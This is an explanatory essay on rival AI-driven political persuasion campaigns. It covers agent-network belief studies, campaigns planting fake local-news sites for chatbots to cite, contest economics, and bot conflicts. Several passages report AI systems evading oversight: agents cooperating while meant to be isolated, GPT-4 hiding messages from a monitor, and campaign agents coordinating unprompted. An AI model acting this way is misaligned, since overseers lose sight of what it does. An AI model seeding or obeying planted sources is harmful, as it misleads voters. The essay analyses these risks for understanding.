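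A correction is worth more if exposing one false claim makes the resident doubt the company's other claims. If she discounted five of them as well, the correction would be worth 1.8 points, six times as much as a new argument. Campaigns should therefore have a strong incentive to expose falsehoods that are public, easy to disprove and embarrassing. If the company advertised that no farm would flood, the farmers could film the one that would flood. They would have much less reason to correct a slightly wrong rainfall figure in one resident's chat.

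Some falsehoods would survive because neither side gains by correcting them. For example, the company and the farmers might both flatter residents by telling them that their garden hoses don't contribute to the water shortage. By contrast, the side that expects to win the vote has a strong reason to refute the foreign state's claim that someone has rigged it, but the side that expects to lose may want to be able to use the claim later.

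Rivals can also add to the falsehoods by accusing each other. In the Central African Republic, the French and Russian operations mixed genuine exposures with false accusations, and a resident who saw both would have had trouble telling which claims were true.

A requirement to be accurate wouldn't affect every campaign equally. For example, when GPT-4o was limited to accurate arguments, it was much better at debunking conspiracy theories than at promoting them. A campaign with the better case would probably gain from a rule that required both sides to be accurate, so it has a reason to publish its sources and challenge its rival to do the same. In the reservoir town, however, both sides have some good arguments, and each might doubt that it would benefit from the rule.

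## What happens when the audience is itself made of AI systems?

AI systems change their stated opinions when other AI systems try to persuade them. In the one large simulation with two opposed campaigns, many agents wavered between the sides. Real campaigns have the simpler aim of getting a chatbot to quote their websites when a voter asks about an election. This has worked at least some of the time with ChatGPT.

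### Why campaign to a chatbot?

A voter who asks ChatGPT about a candidate starts the conversation herself, so a campaign that can influence the answer doesn't have to persuade her to talk to its own chatbot. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, The Standard reports. In the reservoir town, that would be about 10,000 residents, compared with the roughly 440 conversations the water company could expect from showing everyone an ad. At least 38% of voters had already received election information from an AI search summary, according to the Hindustan Times.

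Only 1% of respondents called AI their most credible source. That might not protect them much, because an AI summary could be the only thing a voter reads about an obscure local office.

AI agents could also filter what campaigns send to voters. Suppose a resident's assistant sorts her messages and gives her a summary each morning. The company's and the farmers' systems would have to persuade the assistant before they could reach her. If her neighbours' assistants swapped information with hers, a message that convinced one assistant might spread to the rest.

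### A simulated social network

The closest study to this situation is *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), by researchers at UCLA and Salesforce. Each simulation run uses one policy statement, such as "All gun purchases should require universal background checks", and a social network of 18 to 42 AI agents. The pattern of who follows whom comes from real Twitter data, but the simulation doesn't include the original users or tweets.

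In half the runs, the most-followed agent has instructions to argue for the statement. In the other half, a second persuader, placed fairly far from the first, argues against it. The remaining agents have no instructions to persuade anyone. The researchers combined these two set-ups with five networks, four models and 55 statements, and ran every combination twice, which makes 4,400 runs. Each run has ten rounds with the same steps:

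1. The persuaders post, comment or take other actions.
2. Every other agent reads a feed of up to ten posts with recent replies. It then chooses from nine actions, which include posting, liking, reposting, following someone and doing nothing.
3. Each of these agents answers a question about whether it believes the statement.

The question has seven possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Instead of recording only the answer a model picks, the researchers used the probability it gave to each one. If the answers count from 0 to 6 and p₀ to p₆ are their probabilities, the measure on a scale from 0 to 100 is:

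belief = (100 / 6) × (0p₀ + 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅ + 6p₆)

"Belief" here means only how the model answers a survey question. Suppose an agent gives "neutral" a probability of 90% and "lean to agree" 10%, and one round later gives them 60% and 40%. It would pick "neutral" both times, but its belief has risen from about 52 to 57 (0.52 to 0.57 on the study's own scale, which runs from 0 to 1).

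The researchers also asked each model the question with no network, no posts and no assigned opinion. This shows the model's prior, the answer it gives when nobody is campaigning.

### One persuader against two

With one persuader, 53.4% of the GPT-4o agents moved at least 10 points towards its position and ended up agreeing with the statement. Only 4.5% ended up disagreeing, compared with 25.5% when there were two persuaders.

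Competition also left average opinion on each topic much closer to the model's prior, whereas a single persuader generally pulled it towards its own side. So if the residents' assistants leaned towards building reservoirs before anyone campaigned, two evenly matched campaigns might leave them still leaning that way. Developers could then influence a contest through their models' existing opinions, perhaps unintentionally, as well as by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

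Some priors held up even against a single persuader. After ten rounds, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agents still disagreed on average with statements about cultural norms, such as "Children should always defer to their parents' decisions". But priors didn't determine every outcome. When a small follow-up kept the network the same and reversed the position in the opening post, average opinion moved in the opposite direction in three of the four combinations of model and set-up.

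With two persuaders, 57.8% of GPT-4o agents went through what the researchers call a tug of war, in which an agent starts out neutral and its belief changes direction at least twice. That is about three times the share with one persuader. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share with two persuaders was 69.6%. These agents behave much like the resident whose opinion never settles between two stubborn sources.

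The swings were probably smaller than the figure suggests, since an agent that alternated between 50 and 53 for ten rounds would count as a tug of war. The two set-ups also gave agents different starting opinions, which depended on their position in the network. Many agents began by agreeing with the persuader when there was only one, but most began near the middle when there were two. Only neutral agents can enter a tug of war, so some of the threefold increase may come from having more of them. Still, most agents were on one side or the other by the tenth round, so they weren't all making tiny movements around 50.

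The same problem affects a result about how closely connected the agents were. In the densest network, only 22% to 52% of agents moved at least 10 points towards a lone persuader, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 83% in the sparser ones. The researchers think chatter among the other agents drowned out the persuader. But nearly all the agents in that network already agreed with the persuader at the start, so they had less room to move. With two persuaders, more agents moved towards the side in favour in the densest network than in the sparser ones. Only one of the five networks was this dense, so the pattern could be peculiar to it.

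### Influence from agents with no persuasive role

When two persuaders competed, agents that saw more of one persuader's messages tended to move further towards its position. Each extra message an agent saw directly from the side in favour was associated with a shift of 0.25 to 0.55 points towards that side, depending on the model. For the side against, the shift was 0.37 to 0.69 points. Agents saw about 50 such messages from each side over the ten rounds. The researchers estimate that these added up to 16 to 26 points towards the side in favour and 22 to 32 points towards the side against.

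Agents also passed influence on by repeating what a persuader had said. The total effect was much smaller, about 1.5 to 5.3 points over a run for the side against. For the side in favour, it was clearly detectable with only two of the four models. The evidence for the side against is also somewhat uncertain, because the effect was no longer detectable when the researchers adjusted for the network and topic, but reappeared when they also adjusted for each agent's previous belief.

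These figures are associations and don't show that the messages caused the shifts. Agents choose whom to follow and what to comment on, so an agent already changing its mind may then see more messages from the side it is moving towards. In runs with a single persuader, the number of messages an agent saw hardly predicted its shift, even though most GPT-4o agents were won over. Something other than the number of messages must have mattered there.

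If agents do pass influence on, it would be hard to trace. The water company's system might persuade one resident's assistant, which would then repeat the argument to other assistants as though it were a neighbour's opinion. An investigator who watched only the company's account would miss those later exchanges.

Reading everything the agents wrote might not reveal it either. The agents being persuaded stated a reversal of opinion in only 0.18% of their messages and softened a position in 12.4%. By the third round, 94% of their messages used a type of persuasion that a persuader had already used, such as appealing to what other people think. Many of these matches could be coincidence rather than imitation, because the researchers sorted messages into only six broad types and a message could belong to several.

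The persuaders did not reliably follow their own plans. They planned to mention other people's support in 85% of messages but did so in only 50%. Competition also changed what worked. A friendly, likeable style was more common in a GPT persuader's successful runs when it was alone, but more common in its unsuccessful runs when it had an opponent.

### Would other AI audiences behave the same way?

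The researchers did not compare their agents with people, so the results are not evidence about how human residents would react. They caution that they used only five small networks and repeated each run just once. All the agents in a run used the same model, whereas the assistants in a real town would come from several developers. The study also provides little evidence about whether agents would coordinate without being asked, because they could act only through a fixed menu of social media actions.

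The four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) date from 2024 or 2025. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering are much better at sticking to their initial beliefs, but also much more persuasive when they show others their reasoning. A contest among newer models could therefore have stronger persuaders and an audience that is harder to persuade, and it isn't obvious which would matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, yet it had the highest share of tugs of war. But the belief question allowed only a one-letter answer, so the model may not have been able to reason before answering.

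Stubbornness can be harmful when a model is wrong. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had three AI models diagnose plant diseases from images, debate their diagnoses and give final verdicts. When a model changed its verdict, the researchers recorded which model's reasoning it cited.

| Model | Times it changed another model's verdict | Times another model changed its verdict |
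|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 899 | 267 |
| Grok-4.20-Fast | 446 | 27 |
| Qwen-VL | 155 | 1,206 |

Grok revised its diagnosis in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, but it changed the others' diagnoses hundreds of times. That debate was meant to find the right answer. A campaign would have a reason to make its agent just as unyielding and to have it argue for its side whatever the facts were.

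*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of opinion formation to study how a malicious or hijacked agent could spread misinformation through a group of AI agents. Such an agent may be hard to outvote, since experiments that plant a dishonest debater among honest ones suggest that adding more agents or rounds of debate does little to repair the damage. Training the honest agents never to change their minds would protect them from the dishonest one, but it would also make them ignore good arguments.

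### Campaigning for the AI vote

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms tried to influence chatbots mainly through the web pages they read. Groups on both the left and the right studied how to do this. Eric Wilson, who runs the conservative Center for Campaign Innovation, told The Atlantic, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now", according to The Standard.

On the left, Run for Something, which helps people run for office, built a tool called CampSight to track how chatbots describe its candidates to voters. Jordan Haines, its chief technology officer, explains in WTOP News' *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) that chatbots often search the web when asked a question and write an answer from what they find. Candidates therefore need to appear in ordinary search results, on pages that are easy to summarise. Campaigns have responded by adding questions and answers to their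 websites and describing their policies in more detail.

Some of this work just fixes gaps in what the chatbots find. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for the board of a Denver-area transit district whose race seemed to be missing from the chatbots' information. He arranged profiles on Ballotpedia, an election reference site, for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the race. All the candidates wanted voters to know there was an election, so helping his rivals was in his own interest.

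Other efforts are deceptive. The security firm VisionHeight found 37 linked websites promoting mostly Democratic candidates, and ten of them posed as local news outlets. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that one, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published only 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, a Democrat running for Congress in Michigan. It is unclear who runs the sites, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement.

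The sites were clearly meant for AI readers as well as human ones. They invited AI companies' crawlers to copy their contents, and each listed its articles in a plain-text file called llms.txt. For a while, the fake news sites shared a description that promised community stories "once a content-sourcing workflow exists". Most of the network's articles linked to sources for their claims, such as voting records and mainstream news. The deception was therefore mostly about who was speaking, and someone who checked only whether each claim was true could have missed it.

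### Can campaigns control the answers?

Haines told Marketplace that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. He leads the team that built CampSight, so he has an interest in believing this. The best evidence for his view is a test in which NPR asked ChatGPT and Gemini 37 questions about the ten congressional races.

| Test | Answers citing the network |
|---|---|
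| ChatGPT, congressional races | 19 of 37 |
| ChatGPT, Michigan city council candidates | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini, congressional races | 0 of 37 |

ChatGPT cited a fake local news site in 17 of its 19 answers. When NPR asked which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT cited the Beacon and listed McCann first, saying he had the most detailed published plan.

NPR asked each question only once, and chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so the exact proportions don't mean much. The test also measured citations, and nobody has shown that the answers changed any votes. ChatGPT often cited the sites alongside Ballotpedia or the candidates' own pages, so a voter might have got a similar answer without the sites.

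A consultant's test of the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey shows how unreliable these efforts can be. The website of Jack Ciattarelli, the Republican, earned one of the highest scores for how well it should perform in AI search. But when the consultant's team asked Google's AI what Ciattarelli would do about healthcare, it cited none of his pages and did cite two groups that had endorsed his opponent, Mikie Sherrill, according to Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*. Sherrill's campaign website scored lower, but about half the citations in Google's AI answers about her were to sites she controlled, including her official congressional site. The consultant's team devised the scoring system, so the score may have measured the wrong things.

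Chatbots also make many mistakes that no campaign caused. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, found that leading chatbots gave wrong, incomplete or outdated answers to more than a quarter of basic questions about the midterms, the Hindustan Times reports. Haines adds that asking the same question in another language can produce different sources and a different answer. A favourable answer on one day is therefore weak evidence that a campaign has gained lasting control.

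### A lack of other sources

Another explanation for the fake news sites' success is that ChatGPT had little else to cite, which researchers call a data void. NPR mentions preliminary research that found chatbots cite questionable sources more often when there is little credible reporting. The council candidates fit this pattern, since local races get less coverage and ChatGPT cited the network for all five.

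News organisations may make the voids larger. Many block AI crawlers because the crawlers take their articles without bringing in revenue, and chatbots rarely use paywalled articles. A chatbot could therefore miss excellent reporting on a race, while the campaign's fake newspaper is free and easy to copy. In the reservoir town, the local paper might spend months investigating the company's costs and still influence the residents' assistants less than a website the company set up in an afternoon.

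A lack of sources can't be the only explanation, though, because Gemini cited none of the sites when asked about the same races. They didn't appear on the first page of Google's ordinary search results either. Google may have ranked them low because they were new, or it may have been more cautious about elections, which would explain why Gemini declined to answer seven of the questions. How a developer's system searches for and selects sources seems to matter a lot, so a campaign that succeeds with one chatbot may not succeed with others.

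Material that gets into a chatbot's training data could, in principle, affect its answers even when it doesn't search the web, and the effect could last until the developer trained a replacement. Tim Chambers, a political communications consultant, told Marketplace that candidates need to show up in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use for training. Pro-Kremlin networks of websites have been accused of publishing in bulk to get into training data.

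The American case is evidence only about web search. All 37 sites were set up on 15 September, and ChatGPT was linking to them by late October, so it almost certainly found them while answering. Similarly, a chatbot that repeats a Kremlin claim may have found it online because nobody else had written about the subject. To better test whether training data had this effect, researchers could turn off web search and compare models trained before and after the articles appeared.

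## Which coordination failures can follow?

Rival AI campaigns could waste most of what they spend, tire the audience they share and undermine their own allies. Their systems could also get stuck answering each other, or start cooperating without their operators' knowledge. There seem to be no field studies of these failures in rival persuasion systems, so the evidence comes from economic models, campaigns run by people, simpler bots and a few simulations.

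### Wasted effort

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock described a contest in which rivals spend money to win a prize that only one of them can have. Suppose n campaigns compete for a prize worth V to each, and a campaign's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If it spends x and its rivals spend S between them, it can expect a profit of:

profit = V × x / (x + S) − x

Spending more pays as long as an extra pound adds more than a pound to the expected winnings. The campaign should therefore stop at the point where the extra pound only just pays for itself:

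V × S / (x + S)² = 1

The campaigns are identical, so suppose they all spend the same amount. Then S is (n − 1)x and x + S is nx, which gives:

x = (n − 1)V / n²

| Number of rivals | Each one's chance of winning | Each one's spending, as a share of the prize | Total spending, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 18.75% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 90% |

Suppose winning the reservoir vote is worth £400,000 to each of two sides, the water company and the farmers' group, and nobody else is campaigning. Each side spends £100,000. If a message costs £1 to write and deliver, they send 200,000 messages in total, or four per resident. If AI cuts the cost to a penny, each side still spends £100,000 and still has a 50% chance of winning, but the average resident gets 400 messages. Neither side saves anything because, with both paying the lower price, each side's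 share of the messages still equals its share of the spending.

The model assumes that the operators value winning equally, set their budgets at the same time and care only about average profit. It also assumes that messages work equally well for both sides, that only their relative numbers matter (so a resident's 400th message counts as much as her first) and that nothing else influences the vote.

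Some of these assumptions make little difference. If the chance of winning depends on the square root of spending, so that each extra pound adds less than the one before, two rivals together spend a quarter of the prize's value instead of half. But cheaper messages still change only the number of messages.

Residents' own views matter more. Suppose they count for as much as 50,000 messages on each side. Each operator then spends £50,000 when a message costs £1, but £99,500 when it costs a penny. Cheaper messages nearly double the spending, and residents also receive far more of them.

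The result also changes if only the company gets the cheap messages. The farmers, still paying £1 per message, have so little hope of winning that they spend only about £3,900. The company spends the same and wins 99% of the time. Very little is wasted in this case, whereas giving both sides equally good AI would make the vote fairer but far more wasteful.

People in laboratory versions of the contest waste even more than the model predicts. Roman Sheremeta's 2013 review of 30 such experiments found that participants typically spent 72% more than the predicted amount, partly, it seems, because people enjoy winning for its own sake. An AI system need not enjoy winning, though the operator who sets its budget might. The 2026 midterms are a poor test of the model because the money behind AI-generated ads was so one-sided.

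A spending cap would save the operators money but might not do much for residents. If the town limited each side to £10,000, they could still send every resident 40 messages at a penny each. A levy of 99p per message would work better. Each side would still spend £100,000, but residents would again get four messages each and the town would collect £198,000. The levy would be hard to collect from an operator who hides, such as the foreign state.

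### Attention as a commons

Real residents mute unknown numbers, while those in Tullock's contest read every message they get. Someone annoyed by the company's messages may block the charity's too. Her attention is then a commons, a resource that many parties can use and each has a reason to overuse, because the others bear most of the damage.

Suppose that for every campaign message the town gets per week, another 5% of residents mute all the campaigns. If only the company were campaigning, it would do best to send ten messages a week. Half the residents would still be reading, so residents would read an average of five messages each per week.

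With four campaigns, each does best to send four messages a week, given what the others send. At that total of 16 messages, 80% of residents mute everything, so each campaign gets only 0.8 messages read per resident. If all four sent 2.5 messages, each would get 1.25 read. But if one sent six while the others kept to 2.5, it would get 1.95 read and the others would each get about 0.8.

Telephone polling is probably the best real example of this kind of damage. The response rate to the Pew Research Center's phone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, and Pew thought a surge in automated sales calls had contributed to the later decline. Pollsters hadn't made those calls, but they needed the same people to answer the phone. No one seems to have made a similar measurement of how political texts affect people's willingness to answer the next one.

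Some evidence also suggests that AI agents overuse shared resources. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. The best of the 15 models they tested kept the resource from collapsing in only about 54% of runs. These agents could talk to each other, which rival campaigns might not do. The models are now old and newer ones may be better at restraint, but that wouldn't help much if an operator had told its system to win.

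The simplest remedy is to limit the total number of messages each resident receives from all campaigns. A resident's own AI assistant could enforce the limit by passing on, say, three messages a week. The campaigns would then compete for those three places instead of sending more messages, although they might do that by writing more alarming ones.

### Trust and the liar's dividend

Trust can be a commons too. If residents can't tell honest campaigns from dishonest ones, they have to be equally suspicious of all of them. The foreign state then benefits from its lies, but when residents discover them, they also trust the charity less.

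Most of the decline in Americans' trust in the news happened long before AI could write a campaign message. In Gallup's surveys, the share with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72% in 1976 to 40% in 2020 and 28% in 2025.

Experiments are better evidence about cause, and their results are mixed. In 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in the UK versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain people trusted news on social media less. But in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, even people the AI had misled came to trust generative AI more, so deception may damage trust only once people notice it.

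General suspicion also helps anyone who wants to deny something true. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. Suppose someone leaks a genuine memo in which the water company admits the dam will cost twice the advertised price. If nine out of ten leaked memos in the town are genuine, a resident has good reason to believe this one. But if other campaigns forge so many memos that only one in ten is genuine, the company can call its own memo a forgery, and a sensible resident who can't check will probably agree.

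Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults, published in 2024. Participants read or watched reports of real misconduct by politicians, followed by invented responses from those politicians. When the report was written, politicians who falsely called it misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The false claim mostly failed when the report was a video.

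The video result may not last, because the experiments took place before AI could make convincing videos cheaply. A false denial should work better when viewers know that anyone could have faked the footage. The same study is also evidence against the simplest account of how trust declines, because the false denials didn't reduce participants' general trust in the media. A politician can apparently benefit from a false denial without adding much to the suspicion that makes it believable.

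Residents could rely on honest campaigns again if they could tell who sent a message or made a recording. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving AI agents unique identifiers so that each can build up a reputation. The charity would then suffer for its own lies and not for the foreign state's. An identifier doesn't show that a claim is true, though, and people who leak memos often have good reasons to stay anonymous.

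### Allies at odds

Campaigns on the same side can damage each other as much as rivals do. *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (Reuters, 2024) documents a case that involved people rather than AI. From spring 2020 until mid-2021, the US military used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to attack Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, in order to counter China's growing influence in the region. Reuters identified at least 300 of the accounts on X.

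Sinovac's was the first Covid vaccine available in the Philippines. One part of the US government was discouraging Filipinos from getting vaccinated while another was paying for vaccination in poorer countries. Nobody has measured how many Filipinos the campaign dissuaded. Confidence in vaccines had already collapsed there after a scare over a dengue vaccine in 2017, and supplies were short.

Senior US diplomats responsible for the region knew about the campaign and objected to it, but the military went ahead because it gave more weight to competition with China. The case therefore mixed miscoordination with conflict, and more information alone wouldn't have fixed it. Someone with authority over both the diplomats and the military had to decide which aim came first.

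A government that gave its army and its health ministry separate persuasion systems could repeat the mistake faster. Neither system would be likely to check its messages against the other's unless somebody told it to. Fewer staff would also be there to notice contradictions and object.

AI systems can also fail to coordinate when they agree on the goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2. In the reservoir town, the farmers' and the charity's systems could similarly spoil the "no" campaign if each followed a plan that was sensible on its own.

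This should be one of the easier failures to prevent. Before sending a message, the farmers' AI system could ask the charity's system whether it contradicts any of the charity's messages, and could check thousands this way in an afternoon. But the farmers would have to reveal their plans to an organisation that may oppose them on the next issue. The two groups might settle for a short list of claims that neither will contradict.

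### Reply loops

Two automated systems can also get caught in a loop, each reacting to the other. In 2011 two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon pushed the price of a biology textbook above $23 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out from the daily prices that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, while the second set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%. Both rules were reasonable alone, and neither seller wanted to charge millions.

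Wikipedia has a much longer record of bots acting on each other's work. Its bots are programs that do routine editing, and a revert undoes someone else's edit by restoring an earlier version of the page. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) tracked reverts in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. Over those ten years, the average bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human reverted other humans 3 times. Successive reverts between two bots were typically about a month apart, and some exchanges lasted for years.

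Tsvetkova and colleagues thought the likely cause was that volunteers created and ran bots individually, without a formal way to coordinate with other owners. Most of the conflicts involved bots that maintained links between language editions, which had slightly different naming rules. The researchers also noted that bots make far more edits than people do and that a smaller share of bots' edits were reverts, so the figure of 105 doesn't mean that bots were more prone to conflict.

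When one bot reverts another's edit, the two may not be in conflict. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, examined 561,936 reverts between bots on articles in seven language editions. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never responded. About 95.8% of the reverts were routine repairs to links.

One of the supposed fights was over a page that redirected readers to the article on relations between Japan and the United States. An editor put spaces around the dash in the article's title, so a bot called Xqbot updated the redirect. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, so DarknessBot changed the redirect back. Both bots were using the same code to keep the redirect matched to the article's title, but in the data the second change looks like one bot undoing another's work.

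Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5% of the reverts, and at most 4%, were real conflict between bots. Both were long-standing Wikipedia contributors who had worked for the foundation that runs it, so they may have been inclined to defend its system. They also sorted the reverts mainly by the notes bots leave with their edits, and those notes can be wrong. But they checked samples of the edits themselves, published their data and code, and found some real loops.

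| Bots | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | One wrote links in a long form and the other shortened them, from April 2010 to October 2012 | Mathbot's developer fixed it after someone raised it on a discussion page |
| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II | One repaired references and the other broke them again, 396 times on 15 pages | CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed a bug |
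| RussBot and Cydebot | They moved articles about Super Nintendo games back and forth between two categories | RussBot's developer noticed and removed an outdated instruction |

The last loop started because an administrator told Cydebot about a new category name but forgot to update the page that RussBot relied on. None of these developers disagreed about what their bots should achieve.

Every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined had ended before they found it, because Wikipedia has people and rules for ending such conflicts. A bot needs approval for each task, its operator has to answer complaints, any administrator can block it, and anybody can read its edits. The reservoir campaigns have none of these safeguards in private chats. If the company's and the farmers' systems started rebutting each other under a public post, they could add a reply every minute, or 1,440 a day, until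 somebody noticed.

A persuasion system can avoid the simplest loops by replying to the same account no more than a few times. Loops that run through the audience are harder to catch because no single message would look like a malfunction. The farmers' system might warn of ruined farms, the company's might respond by warning of dry taps, and each might become more alarming whenever it measured that it was losing support.

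### Cooperation that nobody planned

Sometimes the trouble is that agents work together too well. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network with 50 agents, all running Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Ten of them had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The researchers ran three versions, three times each:

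- In the goal-only version, the ten campaign agents knew their aim but not who else shared it.
- In the named-teammates version, they also had a list of the other nine.
- In the strategy-session version, they also proposed tactics every five rounds, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a plan.

| Measure | Goal only | Named teammates | Strategy sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
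| Share of their comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Share of possible links between campaign agents that existed | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

On the first three measures, knowing their teammates' names made the agents coordinate about as closely as holding strategy sessions did. The last two rows suggest that the sessions still helped the campaign reach other users. With only three runs of each version, though, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

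The goal-only column is arguably the most surprising. A campaign agent's nine teammates made up 18% of the other agents but got 82% of its re-shares, even though it hadn't been told who they were. The agents probably found each other through the hashtag and by posting similar messages. They also shared a model and nearly identical instructions, so some of this may be ten copies of one program choosing similar posts.

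It is unclear how spontaneous the teamwork in the named-teammates version was. Orlando and colleagues write that they gave the agents no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but in an appendix they describe this version's prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the agents received more than a list of names. Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, an article from the University of Southern California, reports that the researchers later got consistent results with 500 agents.

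Supposedly separate agents have also cooperated outside social media simulations. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents had worked together during a cybersecurity test in which they were meant to be isolated from each other.

The simulation had only one campaign, so it isn't direct evidence about rivals. But the farmers' and the charity's systems are both campaigning for a no vote, and they could recognise each other as easily as the agents in the goal-only version did. Each might start re-sharing the other's posts because that gets results. Residents would think two independent organisations had reached the same conclusion. In American elections, outside groups can spend unlimited amounts on ads only if they don't coordinate with the candidate, and it isn't clear how that rule would apply to two systems that had only recognised each other.

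The researchers told Ballon that platforms could look less at individual posts and more at whether accounts share the same content and quickly reinforce each other. This would probably have caught the ten campaign agents, whose re-shares were about three times as similar as those of ordinary users. It might also catch enthusiastic volunteers, who behave similarly.

### What makes these failures more likely?

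Most of the seven risk factors that Hammond and colleagues list have an example among these cases.

| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't | Cydebot had the new category name and RussBot didn't |
| Network effects: the pattern of connections changes what spreads | Campaign agents in the simulation re-shared each other's posts, and ordinary users passed them on |
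| Selection pressures: some behaviour survives because it gets results | Operators keep whichever system wins votes, even if it misleads people or exhausts their attention |
| Destabilising dynamics: agents' reactions feed on each other | Two pricing programs drove a textbook above $23 million |
| Commitment and trust: agents can't rely on each other's promises | The company and the farmers would both gain by sending less, but neither expects the other to |
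| Emergent agency: a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has | No clear example here, since every campaign agent in the simulation already had the group's goal |
| Multi-agent security: agents can attack each other or spread an attack | A rival could hide instructions in a web page that the charity's system reads |

The factors can also combine. If the company and the farmers rent the same model, a flaw in it affects both campaigns at once, and each system's reaction to the other's mistake may make things worse. Using different models would reduce that risk, but the driving experiment shows that systems that behave differently can interfere with each other.

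### Could rivals agree to stop?

The company and the farmers would both be better off if they agreed to spend less. In Tullock's contest, each spends £100,000 for a 50% chance of winning £400,000, which gives an expected profit of £100,000. If each spent only £10,000, their chances would be the same and each would have an expected profit of £190,000.

But each side would be tempted to cheat. If the farmers kept to £10,000, the company would do best to spend about £53,000, for an 84% chance of winning and an expected profit of about £284,000. The reservoir vote happens only once, so the company has little to lose by cheating, and the farmers know it.

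Political parties meet again at the next election, which makes a truce more realistic. Suppose cheating once ends the truce for good. The party that cheats gains about £94,000 in that contest and then loses £90,000 in every later one. The truce is worth keeping if, after each contest, there is at least a 51% chance of another. The truce also requires each side to notice when the other cheats, which is easy with television ads and very hard with private chats.

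Human rivals have managed something similar. In the 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren signed the People's Pledge to keep outside groups from advertising. If a group ran an ad supporting one of them, that candidate had to give half the ad's cost to a charity of the opponent's choice. The advocacy group Common Cause found that outside groups accounted for 9% of spending in the race, compared with about half to two thirds in similar races. The pledge worked partly because ads are public and the penalty was clear. It didn't limit the candidates' own spending, and the race was still one of the most expensive of the year.

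Competing AI systems might also learn to hold back against each other without any explicit agreement. German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found in 2020 that in markets with two stations, profit margins rose by 28% when both adopted the software but didn't rise when only one did. The algorithms had probably learned not to undercut each other. Petrol prices are public and change all day, so the algorithms could quickly learn how a competitor reacted. Persuasion systems get slower and noisier feedback, which should make such learning harder. There seems to be no evidence yet that any have learned to hold back in this way.

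Systems that can communicate have more ways to coordinate, and banning them from discussing a deal may not stop them from making one. In a 2024 experiment by Sumeet Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 managed to hide messages in ordinary-looking text from an equally capable monitor 26% of the time. Two campaigns' systems could use the same method in public posts to agree on which subjects to avoid.

Even an open and honest truce has a drawback, because it binds only those who sign it. Suppose the foreign state sends 100,000 messages while the company and the farmers send 20 million between them at a penny each. The state's messages are then about 0.5% of what residents get. If the company and the farmers cut their spending to £10,000 each, the state's share rises to nearly 5% without it sending any more messages.

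## Can an operator control its own persuasion system?

An operator can usually switch its persuasion system off, but may not know what messages the system is sending until thousands of conversations have happened. Staff can read every conversation in a small campaign, but a large campaign would probably have to rely on samples and automated checks. There seems to be no independent test of how well those checks work.

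### From aim to message

Suppose the water company in the reservoir town wants residents to vote yes without resenting it afterwards, because they will be its customers for decades. The company has to turn this aim into an instruction and then into something it can measure.

| Step | The water company's version | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Residents vote yes and still trust the company afterwards | |
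| Instruction | Persuade residents to support the reservoir, using the approved facts | Trust after the vote |
| Measured target | A support score from 0 to 100 for each conversation | Whether the resident meant what she said, and whether she will vote |
| Messages | Whatever raises the score | Anything the score doesn't count |

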